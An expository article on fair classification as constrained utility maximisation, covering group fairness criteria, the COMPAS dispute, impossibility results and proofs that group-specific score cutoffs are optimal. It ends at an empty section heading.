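# Fair classification as constrained utility maximisation

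## Background: binary decisions, scores and measures of group fairness

Fair classification is a field of statistics and machine learning that deals with yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whom to lend to, hire or release before trial. It studies how a decision maker can use data for these decisions without disadvantaging people because of their race, sex or other group, and what the decision maker gives up by doing so. Most of the literature dates from 2016 or later, but the subject is older. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trace it to psychologists who studied educational and employment tests. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary asked whether knowing a student's race improved the prediction of college grades from a test score. In 1971 Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass considered a criterion for hiring tests that is still in use, which requires the share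 of correct predictions among the people a test selects to be the same in every group.

### A lender's decisions

Suppose a bank is deciding which loan applications to approve. For each applicant, the bank knows some features, x, such as income, debts and payment history. It does not know the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank's decision, D, is 1 to approve and 0 to reject. Each applicant also belongs to a group, A, defined by a legally or socially protected category such as sex or race. A decision rule, d(x), gives the probability that the bank approves an applicant with features x. This probability is usually 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the bank decides some cases by lottery.

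The score p(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given x, and it summarises what the features reveal about repayment. If 80 of every 100 applicants with the same features repay, all 100 have a score of 0.8, because nothing in their features distinguishes the 80 who repay from the 20 who don't. The bank never observes p(x) and has only an estimate of it from a statistical model. The simplest way to turn scores into decisions is a lower-bound threshold rule, which approves everyone whose score is above a cutoff.

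A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each decision occurs with each outcome. The invented example below covers two groups of applicants and assumes we know what the rejected applicants would have done, which a real bank seldom finds out.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Group 1, rejected | 15 | 35 | 50 |
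| Group 2, approved | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Group 2, rejected | 20 | 105 | 125 |

In group 1, 60 of 100 applicants would repay, a base rate of 60%. In group 2 the base rate is 80 of 200, or 40%. Five further rates describe what the bank did, with group 1 as the example:

- The selection rate, P(D = 1), is the share of all applicants whom the bank approves: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- The true positive rate (TPR), P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share approved among those who would repay: 45 of 60, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the false negative rate (FNR).
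- The false positive rate (FPR), P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share approved among those who would default: 5 of 40, or 12.5%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV), P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the share of repayers among those approved: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- The false omission rate (FOR), P(Y = 1 | D = 0), is the share of repayers among those rejected: 15 of 50, or 30%.

Readers new to the subject often confuse the true positive rate with the positive predictive value. Both have the same numerator, the 45 good loans, but as Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) explain in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, they count different people in the denominator. The true positive rate divides the good loans by the number of people who would repay, and the positive predictive value divides them by the number of people who got a loan.

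### The criteria

A fairness criterion takes one or two of these rates and requires them to be equal across groups.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | Statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rates |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TPR parity |
| False-positive parity | False positive rate | Predictive equality, FPR parity |
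| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Separation, error rate balance |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | PPV parity |
| Sufficiency | Positive predictive value and false omission rate | Conditional use accuracy equality, overall predictive parity |

The synonyms are a nuisance. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and the terminology has not improved much since. For example, Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use "predictive parity" for the double requirement in the last row.

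Whether the invented bank is fair depends on which measure in the table is used. It satisfies equalized odds, because in group 2 it approves 60 of the 80 who would repay (75%) and 15 of the 120 who would default (12.5%), the same rates as in group 1. It fails demographic parity, with selection rates of 50% in group 1 and 37.5% in group 2. It also fails predictive parity, because 90% of its approved applicants repay in group 1 and only 80% in group 2. The false omission rates also differ, at 30% in group 1 and 16% in group 2.

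Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to check because it requires no information about outcomes. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, gives this as one reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections. First, a bank could satisfy the criterion by choosing good risks in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. A weaker version, conditional statistical parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some factor considered legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions.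 Whether it detects discrimination depends on the factor chosen. For example, an employer can discriminate through an excessive educational requirement, and comparing equally educated applicants will not reveal it.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as the remedy. A perfect predictor always satisfies both. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The weakness of both criteria is that they treat the recorded outcome Y as a measure of what a person deserves. If past injustice has shaped that record, equal error rates measured against it do little good.

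Predictive parity and sufficiency reflect the perspective of whoever has to act on the decision. Under sufficiency, an approval carries the same information about repayment in each group, and so does a rejection.

So far, a positive decision has been something the applicant wants. In criminal justice, Y = 1 usually means that the person reoffends, and a positive decision means detention or a high-risk label. A false positive therefore harms the person, whereas in lending it gives them an undeserved benefit.

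### Calibration

The criteria so far apply to decisions. The best-known requirement on scores is calibration, under which, for example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should turn out to have Y = 1. Calibration within groups requires this of each group separately. Models often meet it without being designed to, because the true score p(x) is calibrated for every group that the features identify, and ordinary training is meant to approximate p(x). In *Classification*, Barocas and his co-authors report that a standard model they trained to predict income from US census data, with no fairness requirement, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

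A score that is calibrated within groups can violate predictive parity once a cutoff is applied, though the literature has at times conflated the two properties. Suppose a calibrated score takes the values 0.9 and 0.6 among applicants above a bank's cutoff, and the bank approves 100 people in each group. In one group, 80 of them have a score of 0.9 and 20 have a score of 0.6, so 72 + 12 = 84 repay. In the other group the proportions are reversed, so 18 + 48 = 66 repay. The positive predictive values are 84% and 66%, even though people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups and the bank used a single cutoff. They differ because positive predictive value is an average over everyone above the cutoff, so it depends on how far above it their scores are. Benger and Ligett stress that even the true probabilities, cut at a single threshold, generally violate sufficiency.

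### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these criteria became a public matter in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), *Machine Bias*. Its subject was COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The maker was a company named Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) notes. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrest records. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, and they counted any score above "low" (5 or more) as a positive. The technical companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, prints the counts, and these rates follow from them:

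| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a score above "low" | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have had a "low" score. As Baumann and colleagues summarise it, Northpointe replied that error rates are the wrong test for a risk scale, and that the right tests are the positive predictive value and the false omission rate, which COMPAS passed. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS passes these tests only roughly, with gaps of four and six percentage points, but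 these are much smaller than the 22-point gap in false positive rates.

So both sides had the facts mostly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this was no coincidence. Write π for a group's base rate. Among people with a positive decision, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The same ratio is also FPR × (1 − π) divided by TPR × π. Setting the two equal gives

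FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal unless the rule produces no false positives or no true positives. Neither redesigning COMPAS nor changing the cutoff could have avoided this. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at a cutoff of 7 as well as at ProPublica's cutoff, which critics thought was too low.

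The identity makes some imbalance between the groups unavoidable but does not determine which one. It also does not fully account for the disparity observed in Broward County. With the base rates there, equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates would require the false positive rate of Black defendants to be about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The observed ratio was 1.9, and the true positive rates also differed widely.

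### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores without a cutoff. They required calibration within groups and two balance conditions: people with Y = 1 should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people with Y = 0. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

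In a group with base rate π, calibration makes the average score equal to π. Let u be the average score of people with Y = 1 and v that of people with Y = 0. Then πu + (1 − π)v = π, which rearranges to (1 − π)v = π(1 − u). If u and v are the same in both groups but π differs, the equation can hold in both only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

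Similar arithmetic rules out other combinations. A group's selection rate equals π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Under equalized odds, groups with different base rates therefore have different selection rates, which violates demographic parity, unless the rule is useless because it approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. A group's base rate also equals its selection rate times its PPV plus its rejection rate times its FOR. If these quantities were equal across groups, the base rates would be equal too, so demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists later results that extend the conflict between calibration and equal error rates to a weaker form of calibration.

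It is arithmetically possible to satisfy some weaker pairs of criteria even when base rates differ. A rule can meet both predictive parity and equal opportunity if its false positive rates differ between groups to offset the difference in base rates. It can also meet both demographic parity and predictive parity if its false omission rates differ.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, the score is calibrated, and the cutoff is 0.5 for everyone. The positive predictive values are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Separate cutoffs can equalise the error rates, but the positive predictive value in the second group then drops to 53.9% and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

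### From criteria to the best rule

A decision maker who has chosen a fairness criterion can apply it at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by transforming the features so that they carry no information about group membership. Any model trained on the new data inherits this property, whatever it is used for.

In-processing builds the fairness requirement into model training. It can preserve the most utility because the optimisation takes the requirement into account, but it needs access to the raw data and the training code.

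Post-processing does not change the trained model, only how its scores become decisions, typically by setting a different cutoff for each group. It works even when the model's inner workings are secret. A common objection is that it explicitly uses group membership.

A fairness criterion alone does not determine which decision rule to adopt. A bank satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds if it rejects everyone or draws lots. Hardt and colleagues made this point about equalized odds, so they assigned a loss to each kind of error and looked for the rule with the smallest expected loss among those that meet the criterion. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) put the problem in general form for pretrial detention. They observed that many rules satisfy any given criterion, and assumed that a policymaker would choose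 the one with the highest utility, weighing the crimes that detention prevents against the cost of detaining people.

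## The optimisation problem: decision rule, utility function and fairness constraint

To compare decision rules, a bank must assign a value to each of the four possible results of a decision. The symbol u_ij denotes the decision-maker utility of decision i when the outcome is j. Thus u11 is the value of a loan that the customer repays, u10 of a loan that ends in default, u01 of turning away someone who would have repaid, and u00 of turning away someone who would have defaulted. This notation follows Wilms and Heitz (2026), *Fairness vs Performance*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, used a matrix of costs instead of utilities and chose the prediction with the lowest expected cost for each case.

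The four numbers can be anything, as long as the bank would lend to a customer it knew would repay (u11 > u01) and refuse one it knew would default (u00 > u10).

### Expected utility and the best unconstrained rule

Take an applicant with features x. The bank approves with probability d(x), and the applicant would repay with probability p(x). The decision depends only on x and perhaps on a lottery, so the probability of each result is a product of the two. The expected utility from this applicant is

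d·p·u11 + d·(1 − p)·u10 + (1 − d)·p·u01 + (1 − d)·(1 − p)·u00.

Collecting the terms that contain d turns this into

d(x)(αp(x) + β) + (u01 − u00)p(x) + u00,

where α = u11 − u10 + u00 − u01 and β = u10 − u00. The last two terms are the same whatever the bank decides. Over the whole population, therefore,

E[U] = E[d(x)(αp(x) + β)] + a constant.

The bracket is the expected gain from approving the applicant instead of rejecting them. For a certain defaulter (p = 0) it equals β, which is negative. For a certain repayer (p = 1) it equals α + β = u11 − u01, which is positive. In between it rises in a straight line. Without a fairness constraint, the bank does best by approving everyone for whom the bracket is positive, that is, everyone with

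p(x) > −β/α.

This is a lower-bound threshold rule with one cutoff for all groups. Lotteries do not increase the bank's utility, since the bank is indifferent only about applicants exactly at the cutoff.

Suppose a loan earns 10 if the customer repays and loses 60 if not, and a rejection is worth nothing. Then α = 70, β = −60, and the bank should lend only to people with a score above 60/70, or 86%. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) adds that the bank could put the money into another line of business. If that would earn 2, each rejection is worth 2 and the cutoff rises to 62/70, or 89%. The scores stay the same, but some decisions change, which may change how fair the system is. The paper concludes that it is a mistake to call a prediction model fair or unfair before knowing how someone will use it.

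Several familiar objectives are special cases of the same formula.

| Objective | u11 | u10 | u01 | u00 | α | β | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Cost-sensitive loss (as a negative utility) | 0 | −c | −(1 − c) | 0 | 1 | −c | c |
| Immediate utility | 1 − c | −c | 0 | 0 | 1 | −c | c |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the decision matches the outcome. Cost-sensitive loss assigns a loss of c to each false positive and 1 − c to each false negative, with c between 0 and 1. Immediate utility is the objective that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used for pretrial detention, E[Yd(X) − cd(X)], where Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released and d(X) is the probability of detention. The first term is proportional to the number of violent crimes that detention prevents, and the second to the number of people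 detained. Here c is the disutility of detaining one person, in units of crime prevented. The last two rows of the table have the same α and β, so their objectives differ only by a constant and rank all decision rules in the same order.

The decision rule is the same here and in both papers, but the symbols differ. Baumann and colleagues use α for what is α + β here, so their cutoff is −β/(α − β). In Scantamburlo and colleagues, α is the profit on a repaid loan, β the loss on a default and γ the return on the alternative investment, so the cutoff is (β + γ)/(α + β).

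### A running example

The rest of the analysis uses the example of a bank whose applicants come from two groups of equal size. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 in group 0 and between 0.2 and 1 in group 1, so the base rates are 40% and 60%. A repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 1, and a rejection is worth 0. This gives α = 2 and β = −1, so the bank's utility per applicant is E[d(x)(2p(x) − 1)] and the unconstrained cutoff is 0.5.

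In group 0, the bank approves the applicants with scores from 0.5 to 0.8, which is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the group. Their average score is 0.65, so the average loan earns 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and the group yields 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.1125 per applicant. In group 1, the bank approves scores from 0.5 to 1, or 62.5% of the group. The average score is 0.75, the average loan earns 0.5, and the group yields 0.3125 per applicant. With groups of equal size, overall utility is the mean of the two, 0.2125 per applicant.

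Because α and β are the same as for accuracy, this rule also makes as many correct decisions as possible, 71.25% of them. It fails every fairness criterion from the previous section:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| True positive rate | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate | 21.9% | 39.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 75% |
| False omission rate | 25% | 35% |

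The single cutoff still meets one definition of fairness, which Mitchell and colleagues call single-threshold fairness, because the bank treats people with the same score alike, whatever their group. The rule also earns the bank the most it can from each group separately.

The gaps could remain even if the groups had equal base rates. Suppose scores were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 in one group and from 0 to 1 in the other. Both groups would have a base rate of 50%, but a cutoff of 0.7 would select 17% of the first and 30% of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk but different shares of high-risk people.

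### The fairness criteria as functions of the rule

A fairness constraint restricts d, so we now write each criterion in terms of d. Let E_a be the average within group a, and π_a that group's base rate. For now, x includes group membership, so p(x) is the probability of repayment given the group and the other features.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal across groups | Linear in d? |
|---|---|---|
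| Demographic parity | E_a[d] | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | E_a[d·p] / π_a | Yes |
| False-positive parity | E_a[d·(1 − p)] / (1 − π_a) | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Both of the two preceding rates | Yes (two constraints) |
| Predictive parity | E_a[d·p] / E_a[d] | No |
| Sufficiency | The preceding rate and E_a[(1 − d)·p] / E_a[1 − d] | No |

A rate is linear in d if mixing two rules mixes their rates in the same proportion. In group 1 of the running example, a strict rule that approves only scores above 0.8 has a selection rate of 25% and a positive predictive value of 90%. A lax rule that approves everyone has a selection rate of 100% and a positive predictive value of 60%. Suppose the bank chooses between the rules by tossing a coin for each applicant. Its selection rate is then 62.5%, halfway between the two. Its positive predictive value is 66% rather than the halfway figure of 75%, because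 four fifths of the approvals come from the lax rule. Positive predictive value is not linear because its denominator is the number of people the bank approves, whereas the population fixes the denominators of selection rates and error rates, as the table shows.

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) write the gap between two groups under each linear criterion as E[d(x)w(x)], where w(x) measures how much approving a person with features x adds to the gap. For the gap in selection rates (group 1 minus group 0), the weight is 1 divided by the group's share of the population, with a minus sign for group 0. In the running example, that is +2 for everyone in group 1 and −2 for everyone in group 0. For the gap in true positive rates, the weights are +p(x)/0.3 for group 1 and −p(x)/0.2 for group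 0, where 0.3 and 0.2 are the shares of the whole population who belong to each group and would repay. Approving a group 0 applicant with a score of 0.8 therefore narrows this gap four times as much as approving one with a score of 0.2, whereas both approvals count the same under demographic parity.

The table does not list every linear criterion. Conditional statistical parity adds one linear constraint for each level of the legitimate factor. Equal accuracy across groups is also linear, and Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, treat it together with the three basic criteria for several protected attributes at once. Their analysis builds on the fact that a group's true positive rate is the selection rate among its members with Y = 1.

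Expected utility, like the fairness constraint, is linear in the decision rule d, so the bank maximises one weighted average of d while holding others fixed. Zeng et al. point out that statisticians solve the same problem when they look for the test most likely to detect a real effect at a given rate of false alarms. Their solution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, also applies to fair classification and leads to the group-specific cutoffs in the next section.

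Predictive parity is not itself a linear constraint, but it becomes one if the common positive predictive value is fixed at some number k. The requirement is then E_a[d·(p − k)] = 0 in each group. Because predictive parity leaves k open, the bank also has to search for the best k.

### Exact constraints, tolerances, penalties and two objectives

Let G(d) be the gap between the groups in the chosen rate. The strictest formulation maximises E[U] subject to G(d) = 0. This can greatly reduce expected utility, so a decision maker may allow a small gap, |G(d)| ≤ δ. In the running example, the selection rates differ by 25 percentage points under the unconstrained rule. A tolerance of δ = 0.3 would therefore change nothing, while δ = 0.1 would require the bank to close more than half of the gap. For equalized odds, Zeng and colleagues apply the tolerance to the larger of the two gaps.

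A penalty moves fairness into the objective. The bank maximises E[U] − λ|G(d)|, where λ is the utility it will give up per unit of gap. With λ = 0.5, it would give up as much as 0.005 per applicant to bring the selection rates one percentage point closer together. λ can represent how much the decision maker cares about fairness, or it can be only a device for solving the problem with a tolerance. Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018) used it as a device in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*. They studied how to assign cases to judges of differing severity, set limits on the difference between groups in the share of favourable decisions, and moved those limits into the objective, each with its own multiplier.

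A tolerance δ caps the gap, however much utility is lost in meeting it. A penalty λ sets how much utility is deducted per unit of gap, so the size of the gap is known only once the problem is solved. A court or regulator will usually find it easier to verify compliance with a tolerance, because checking |G(d)| ≤ δ requires only the decisions and their outcomes, not the bank's profits. For the linear criteria, every δ has a λ at which the same rule is optimal. This is because choosing between two rules by a fair coin toss gives the average of their utilities and a gap no larger than the average of their gaps. The best achievable utility is therefore a concave function of the permitted gap, and every point on its curve is optimal for some penalty. Under predictive parity, the gap does not average in this way, so a matching λ is not guaranteed.

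The same argument implies that each further equal reduction in the gap lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. Zeng and her co-authors prove this for every linear criterion.

Neither δ nor λ has to be fixed in advance. Wilms and Heitz treat utility and fairness as two objectives and compute the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which neither objective can be improved without worsening the other. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, had similarly examined how high accuracy can be at a given level of fairness. The frontier is useful in a discrimination case, where one issue may be whether the decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. Someone still has to choose a point on the frontier, and Scantamburlo and colleagues assign that choice, along with the choice of criterion, to the decision maker, because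 the people who build the prediction model rarely know enough about the social and business context.

### A cap on the number selected

Many decision makers can select only a limited number of people. A university has a fixed number of places, and a jail has a fixed number of beds. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) represents this limit as a quota q on the share selected, E[d(x)] ≤ q, with q = 1 for a decision maker who faces no limit. The quota is one more linear constraint. In the running example, the unconstrained rule approves half of all applicants, so a quota of 60% has no effect. A quota of 30% raises the cutoff to 0.66, and the rule then approves 17.5% of group 0 and 42.5% of group 1.

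A cap on the share of people selected can also replace the cost parameter c. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the rule that maximises E[Yd] − cE[d] also maximises E[Yd] among rules that select a particular share of people, f(c). Let d* be the best rule for a given c, and let f(c) be the share it selects. Any other rule that selects the same share has the same cost, cE[d], so if it had a larger E[Yd], it would also beat d* on the original objective, contradicting the choice of d* as the best rule. As c rises from 0 to 1, f(c) falls steadily from 1 to 0, so each share corresponds to exactly one cost. Without a fairness constraint, that cost is the lowest score among those selected. The result also holds under demographic parity, conditional statistical parity and false-positive parity, provided that scores are distributed continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no gaps.

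The bank with a 30% quota therefore behaves like a bank with unlimited funds and c = 0.66, for which a default costs almost twice what a repaid loan earns. This equivalence helps in practice with detention, because few people could say how many prevented crimes justify detaining one person. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors avoided the question in their study of Broward County by fixing the share detained at 30%, about the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk, and looking for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime.

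### Assumptions

The formulation takes the goal and the two options as given, an assumption that Mitchell and colleagues question first. A college that admits students to maximise their future grades has already narrowed the purposes of higher education, and a court that chooses between release and detention has ruled out text-message reminders, help with transport and other ways of getting defendants to appear. A fairness constraint that equalises how often each group receives a decision does not make a bad pair of options acceptable. Once the goal and options are chosen, the mathematics depends on five further assumptions.

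This setup assumes that the decision maker knows p(x). If the decision maker uses an estimate instead, the single cutoff is optimal only if the estimate is good. Suppose the bank in the running example overestimates every score in group 1 by 0.1. Its cutoff of 0.5 then admits people whose true score is 0.4, and the selection rate in group 1 rises from 62.5% to 75%, at a loss to the bank. Finding the possible trade-offs requires less information than making the decisions. Wilms and Heitz observe that utility and fairness depend only on the fraction of people the rule selects at each score in each group. The distribution of scores within each group is therefore enough to locate the frontier, and it is easier to estimate than every individual's score.

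The framework assumes that utilities are the same for everyone. Immediate utility gives all violent crimes the same weight and subtracts the same c for detaining a single parent as for detaining anyone else. A bank's four numbers are likewise the same for small and large loans. With individual values α(x) and β(x), the bank would approve whenever α(x)p(x) + β(x) is positive, but this rule is no longer a single cutoff on the score. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors kept the simpler version because individual costs and benefits are hard to estimate. The assumption is more doubtful for the utility of the people decided about, which a later section discusses. Mitchell and her co-authors note that refusing someone a loan for education is likely to affect their life quite differently from refusing them a similar sum for a holiday home.

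The formulation assumes that total utility is a sum over individuals and that each person's outcome Y does not depend on what the bank decides about others. The second assumption fails if refusing a loan to one member of a family makes it harder for another to repay. A quota makes applicants compete for places but does not violate this assumption, because it does not change whether any of them would repay.

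Corbett-Davies and his co-authors chose the word "immediate" to make clear that their measure of utility excludes the long-term, systemic effects of a decision rule. For example, people may change their behaviour once they know the rule, and Mitchell and her co-authors cite work by Bernard Harcourt showing that predictive decisions can then reduce social welfare. *Classification in Equilibrium* allows people to adapt strategically to the rule and finds that the best rule still has a single cutoff, though it may select the people below the cutoff instead of those above it.

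The bank observes each person's group membership. Without it, the bank could not apply different rules to different groups, and nobody could measure the gap directly. Zeng and colleagues extend their results to the case where the training data record group membership, so the gap can be measured, but the rule may not use it. In that case, demographic parity, equal opportunity and false-positive parity are still linear in d, with weights that depend on how likely a person with features x is to belong to each group. If the training data do not record group membership either, the decision maker may have to infer it, which is a harder problem.

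## The solution for selection-rate and error-rate constraints: a separate threshold for each group

Under demographic parity, equal opportunity or false-positive parity, the bank's best rule is still to approve applicants who score above a cutoff, but each group has its own cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for demographic parity and false-positive parity, and also for conditional statistical parity, where the cutoff depends on the legitimate factor as well as the group. Other researchers had already proposed group-specific cutoffs, but nobody had proved that they were optimal.

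### Why the best rule is a cutoff in each group

Under demographic parity, the bank should approve the top-scoring applicants in each group up to the shared selection rate, whatever that rate is. Suppose a rule instead approves someone in group 0 with a score of 0.4 and rejects someone else in group 0 with a score of 0.7. Swapping the two decisions would keep the group's selection rate the same and raise expected utility by α(0.7 − 0.4), where α is positive, so the rule is not optimal. The bank could get the same result as approving the top scorers in each group by converting each score to a percentile within the applicant's group and applying one cutoff to the percentiles.

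Under false-positive parity, a one-for-one swap changes the group's false positive rate and so may break the equality. The bank has to swap applicants at a ratio that keeps the number of false positives the same. Suppose it rejects 100 applicants with a score of 0.4, of whom 60 would default. It can then approve 200 applicants from the same group with a score of 0.7, of whom 60 would also default. The number of good loans rises from 40 to 140.

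In symbols, let the bank reject a small number ε of applicants with score q and approve m applicants from the same group with a higher score r. False positives stay constant if

m(1 − r) = ε(1 − q), so m = ε(1 − q)/(1 − r),

which is more than ε. Since the number of defaulters among the approved has not changed, the m − ε extra approvals amount to m − ε extra repaid loans. Each adds u11 − u01 to the bank's utility.

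To complete the proof, Corbett-Davies and his co-authors show that every rule without a cutoff allows this kind of exchange. Suppose the rule d is not a cutoff rule in some group, and let t be the cutoff that would approve the same share of that group. Then d approves some people below t and rejects equally many above it. A new rule, d′, rejects everyone below a score t1, approves everyone above a score t2 and otherwise copies d, where t1 is below t, t2 is above t, and both are chosen so that d′ adds as many people as it removes. The people it adds have higher scores than those it removes, so the false positive rate falls. Lowering t1 lets some of the removed people back in, until the false positive rate returns to its old level. Now d′ approves more people than d with the same false positive rate, so its utility is higher.

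The theorem does not cover equal opportunity, but the same exchange works if the bank holds true positives constant instead. Among 100 applicants with a score of 0.4, 40 would repay, as would 40 of 50 applicants with a score of 0.8. Lending to the 50 instead of the 100 keeps the true positive rate the same and cuts defaults from 60 to 10. In 2019 Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues derived an expression for calculating the group-specific cutoffs for equal opportunity.

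These exchanges do not change the group's rate, so they do not change the gap between groups. Cutoffs are therefore also optimal when the constraint allows a gap of up to δ.

### Where the cutoffs lie

The exchange argument establishes the shape of the best rule but not the position of its cutoffs. For that, the bank can attach a price λ to the gap between the groups, as in the penalty formulation of the previous section. Subtracting λ times the gap, E[d(x)w(x)], from expected utility gives, apart from a constant,

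E[d(x)(αp(x) + β − λw(x))].

The bank maximises this by looking at each applicant separately and approving whenever

αp(x) + β > λw(x).

The left side is the expected gain from approving the applicant, and the right side is the penalty for how much the approval widens the gap. The penalty is negative for members of the disadvantaged group because approving them narrows the gap.

It takes only a few lines to show that this rule also solves the problem with a tolerance. Call the rule d*, let λ be zero or positive, and suppose the gap under d* is exactly δ. Since d* maximises utility minus λ times the gap, any other rule d satisfies

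E[U(d)] ≤ E[U(d*)] − λ(δ − G(d)).

If d meets the constraint, G(d) is at most δ, so subtracting the last term cannot increase the total, and d does no better than d*. This is the argument behind the generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Zeng and colleagues use to solve the problem for every linear criterion. Here the permitted gap δ replaces the permitted false-alarm rate of a statistical test.

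Substituting each criterion's weights gives explicit cutoffs. For accuracy, α = 2 and β = −1, so the bank approves when p(x) > 1/2 + λw(x)/2. Under demographic parity, w(x) is 1/n_1 in group 1 and −1/n_0 in group 0, where n_a is the share of all applicants who belong to group a. This gives the first row of this table. Under the two error-rate criteria, w(x) depends on the score, so we have to solve the condition for p(x).

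| Constraint | Cutoff in group 1 | Cutoff in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + λ/(2n_1) | 1/2 − λ/(2n_0) |
| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − λ/r_1) | 1/(2 + λ/r_0) |
| False-positive parity | (1 + λ/s_1)/(2 + λ/s_1) | (1 − λ/s_0)/(2 − λ/s_0) |

Here r_a = n_a·π_a is the share of all applicants who are in group a and would repay, and s_a = n_a(1 − π_a) is the share who are in group a and would default. For other utilities, the cutoffs under demographic parity are −β/α + λ/(αn_1) and −β/α − λ/(αn_0).

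If λ is 0, every cutoff in the table is 1/2. As λ increases, the cutoff rises in group 1 and falls in group 0, the gap shrinks and utility drops. The bank should therefore use the smallest λ that brings the gap within the tolerance. If the unconstrained rule favours group 0 instead, λ is negative and the cutoffs move the other way. Menon and Williamson (2017) explain in *The cost of fairness in classification* that λ can be negative because a limit on the size of the gap is two constraints, one for each direction, and λ is the difference between their multipliers.

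Under demographic parity, the cutoff moves further in the smaller group. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) derived the same formula in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* and pointed out that the adjustment depends on group size. If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, group 0's cutoff moves four times as far as group 1's, because moving the larger group's cutoff changes more decisions. The average of the two cutoffs, weighted by group size, stays at 1/2.

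Menon and Williamson had earlier derived score cutoffs that vary from person to person, by treating the fairness constraint as a second prediction problem. Suppose an observer who sees only the bank's decisions guesses that approved applicants belong to group 1 and rejected applicants to group 0. The gap in selection rates equals 1 minus the sum of the observer's error rates in the two groups. In the running example, the unconstrained rule gives the observer an error rate of 37.5% in each group, so the gap is 1 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25. Under demographic parity, the observer does no better than a coin toss. The bank must therefore predict repayment as accurately as possible while revealing little about group membership through its decisions.

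The framework also covers constraints on the ratio of selection rates. The best-known example is the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the lower selection rate should be at least four fifths of the higher one. This constraint, E_0[d] − 0.8·E_1[d] ≥ 0, is also linear in d, so group-specific cutoffs are again optimal.

### The running example under three constraints

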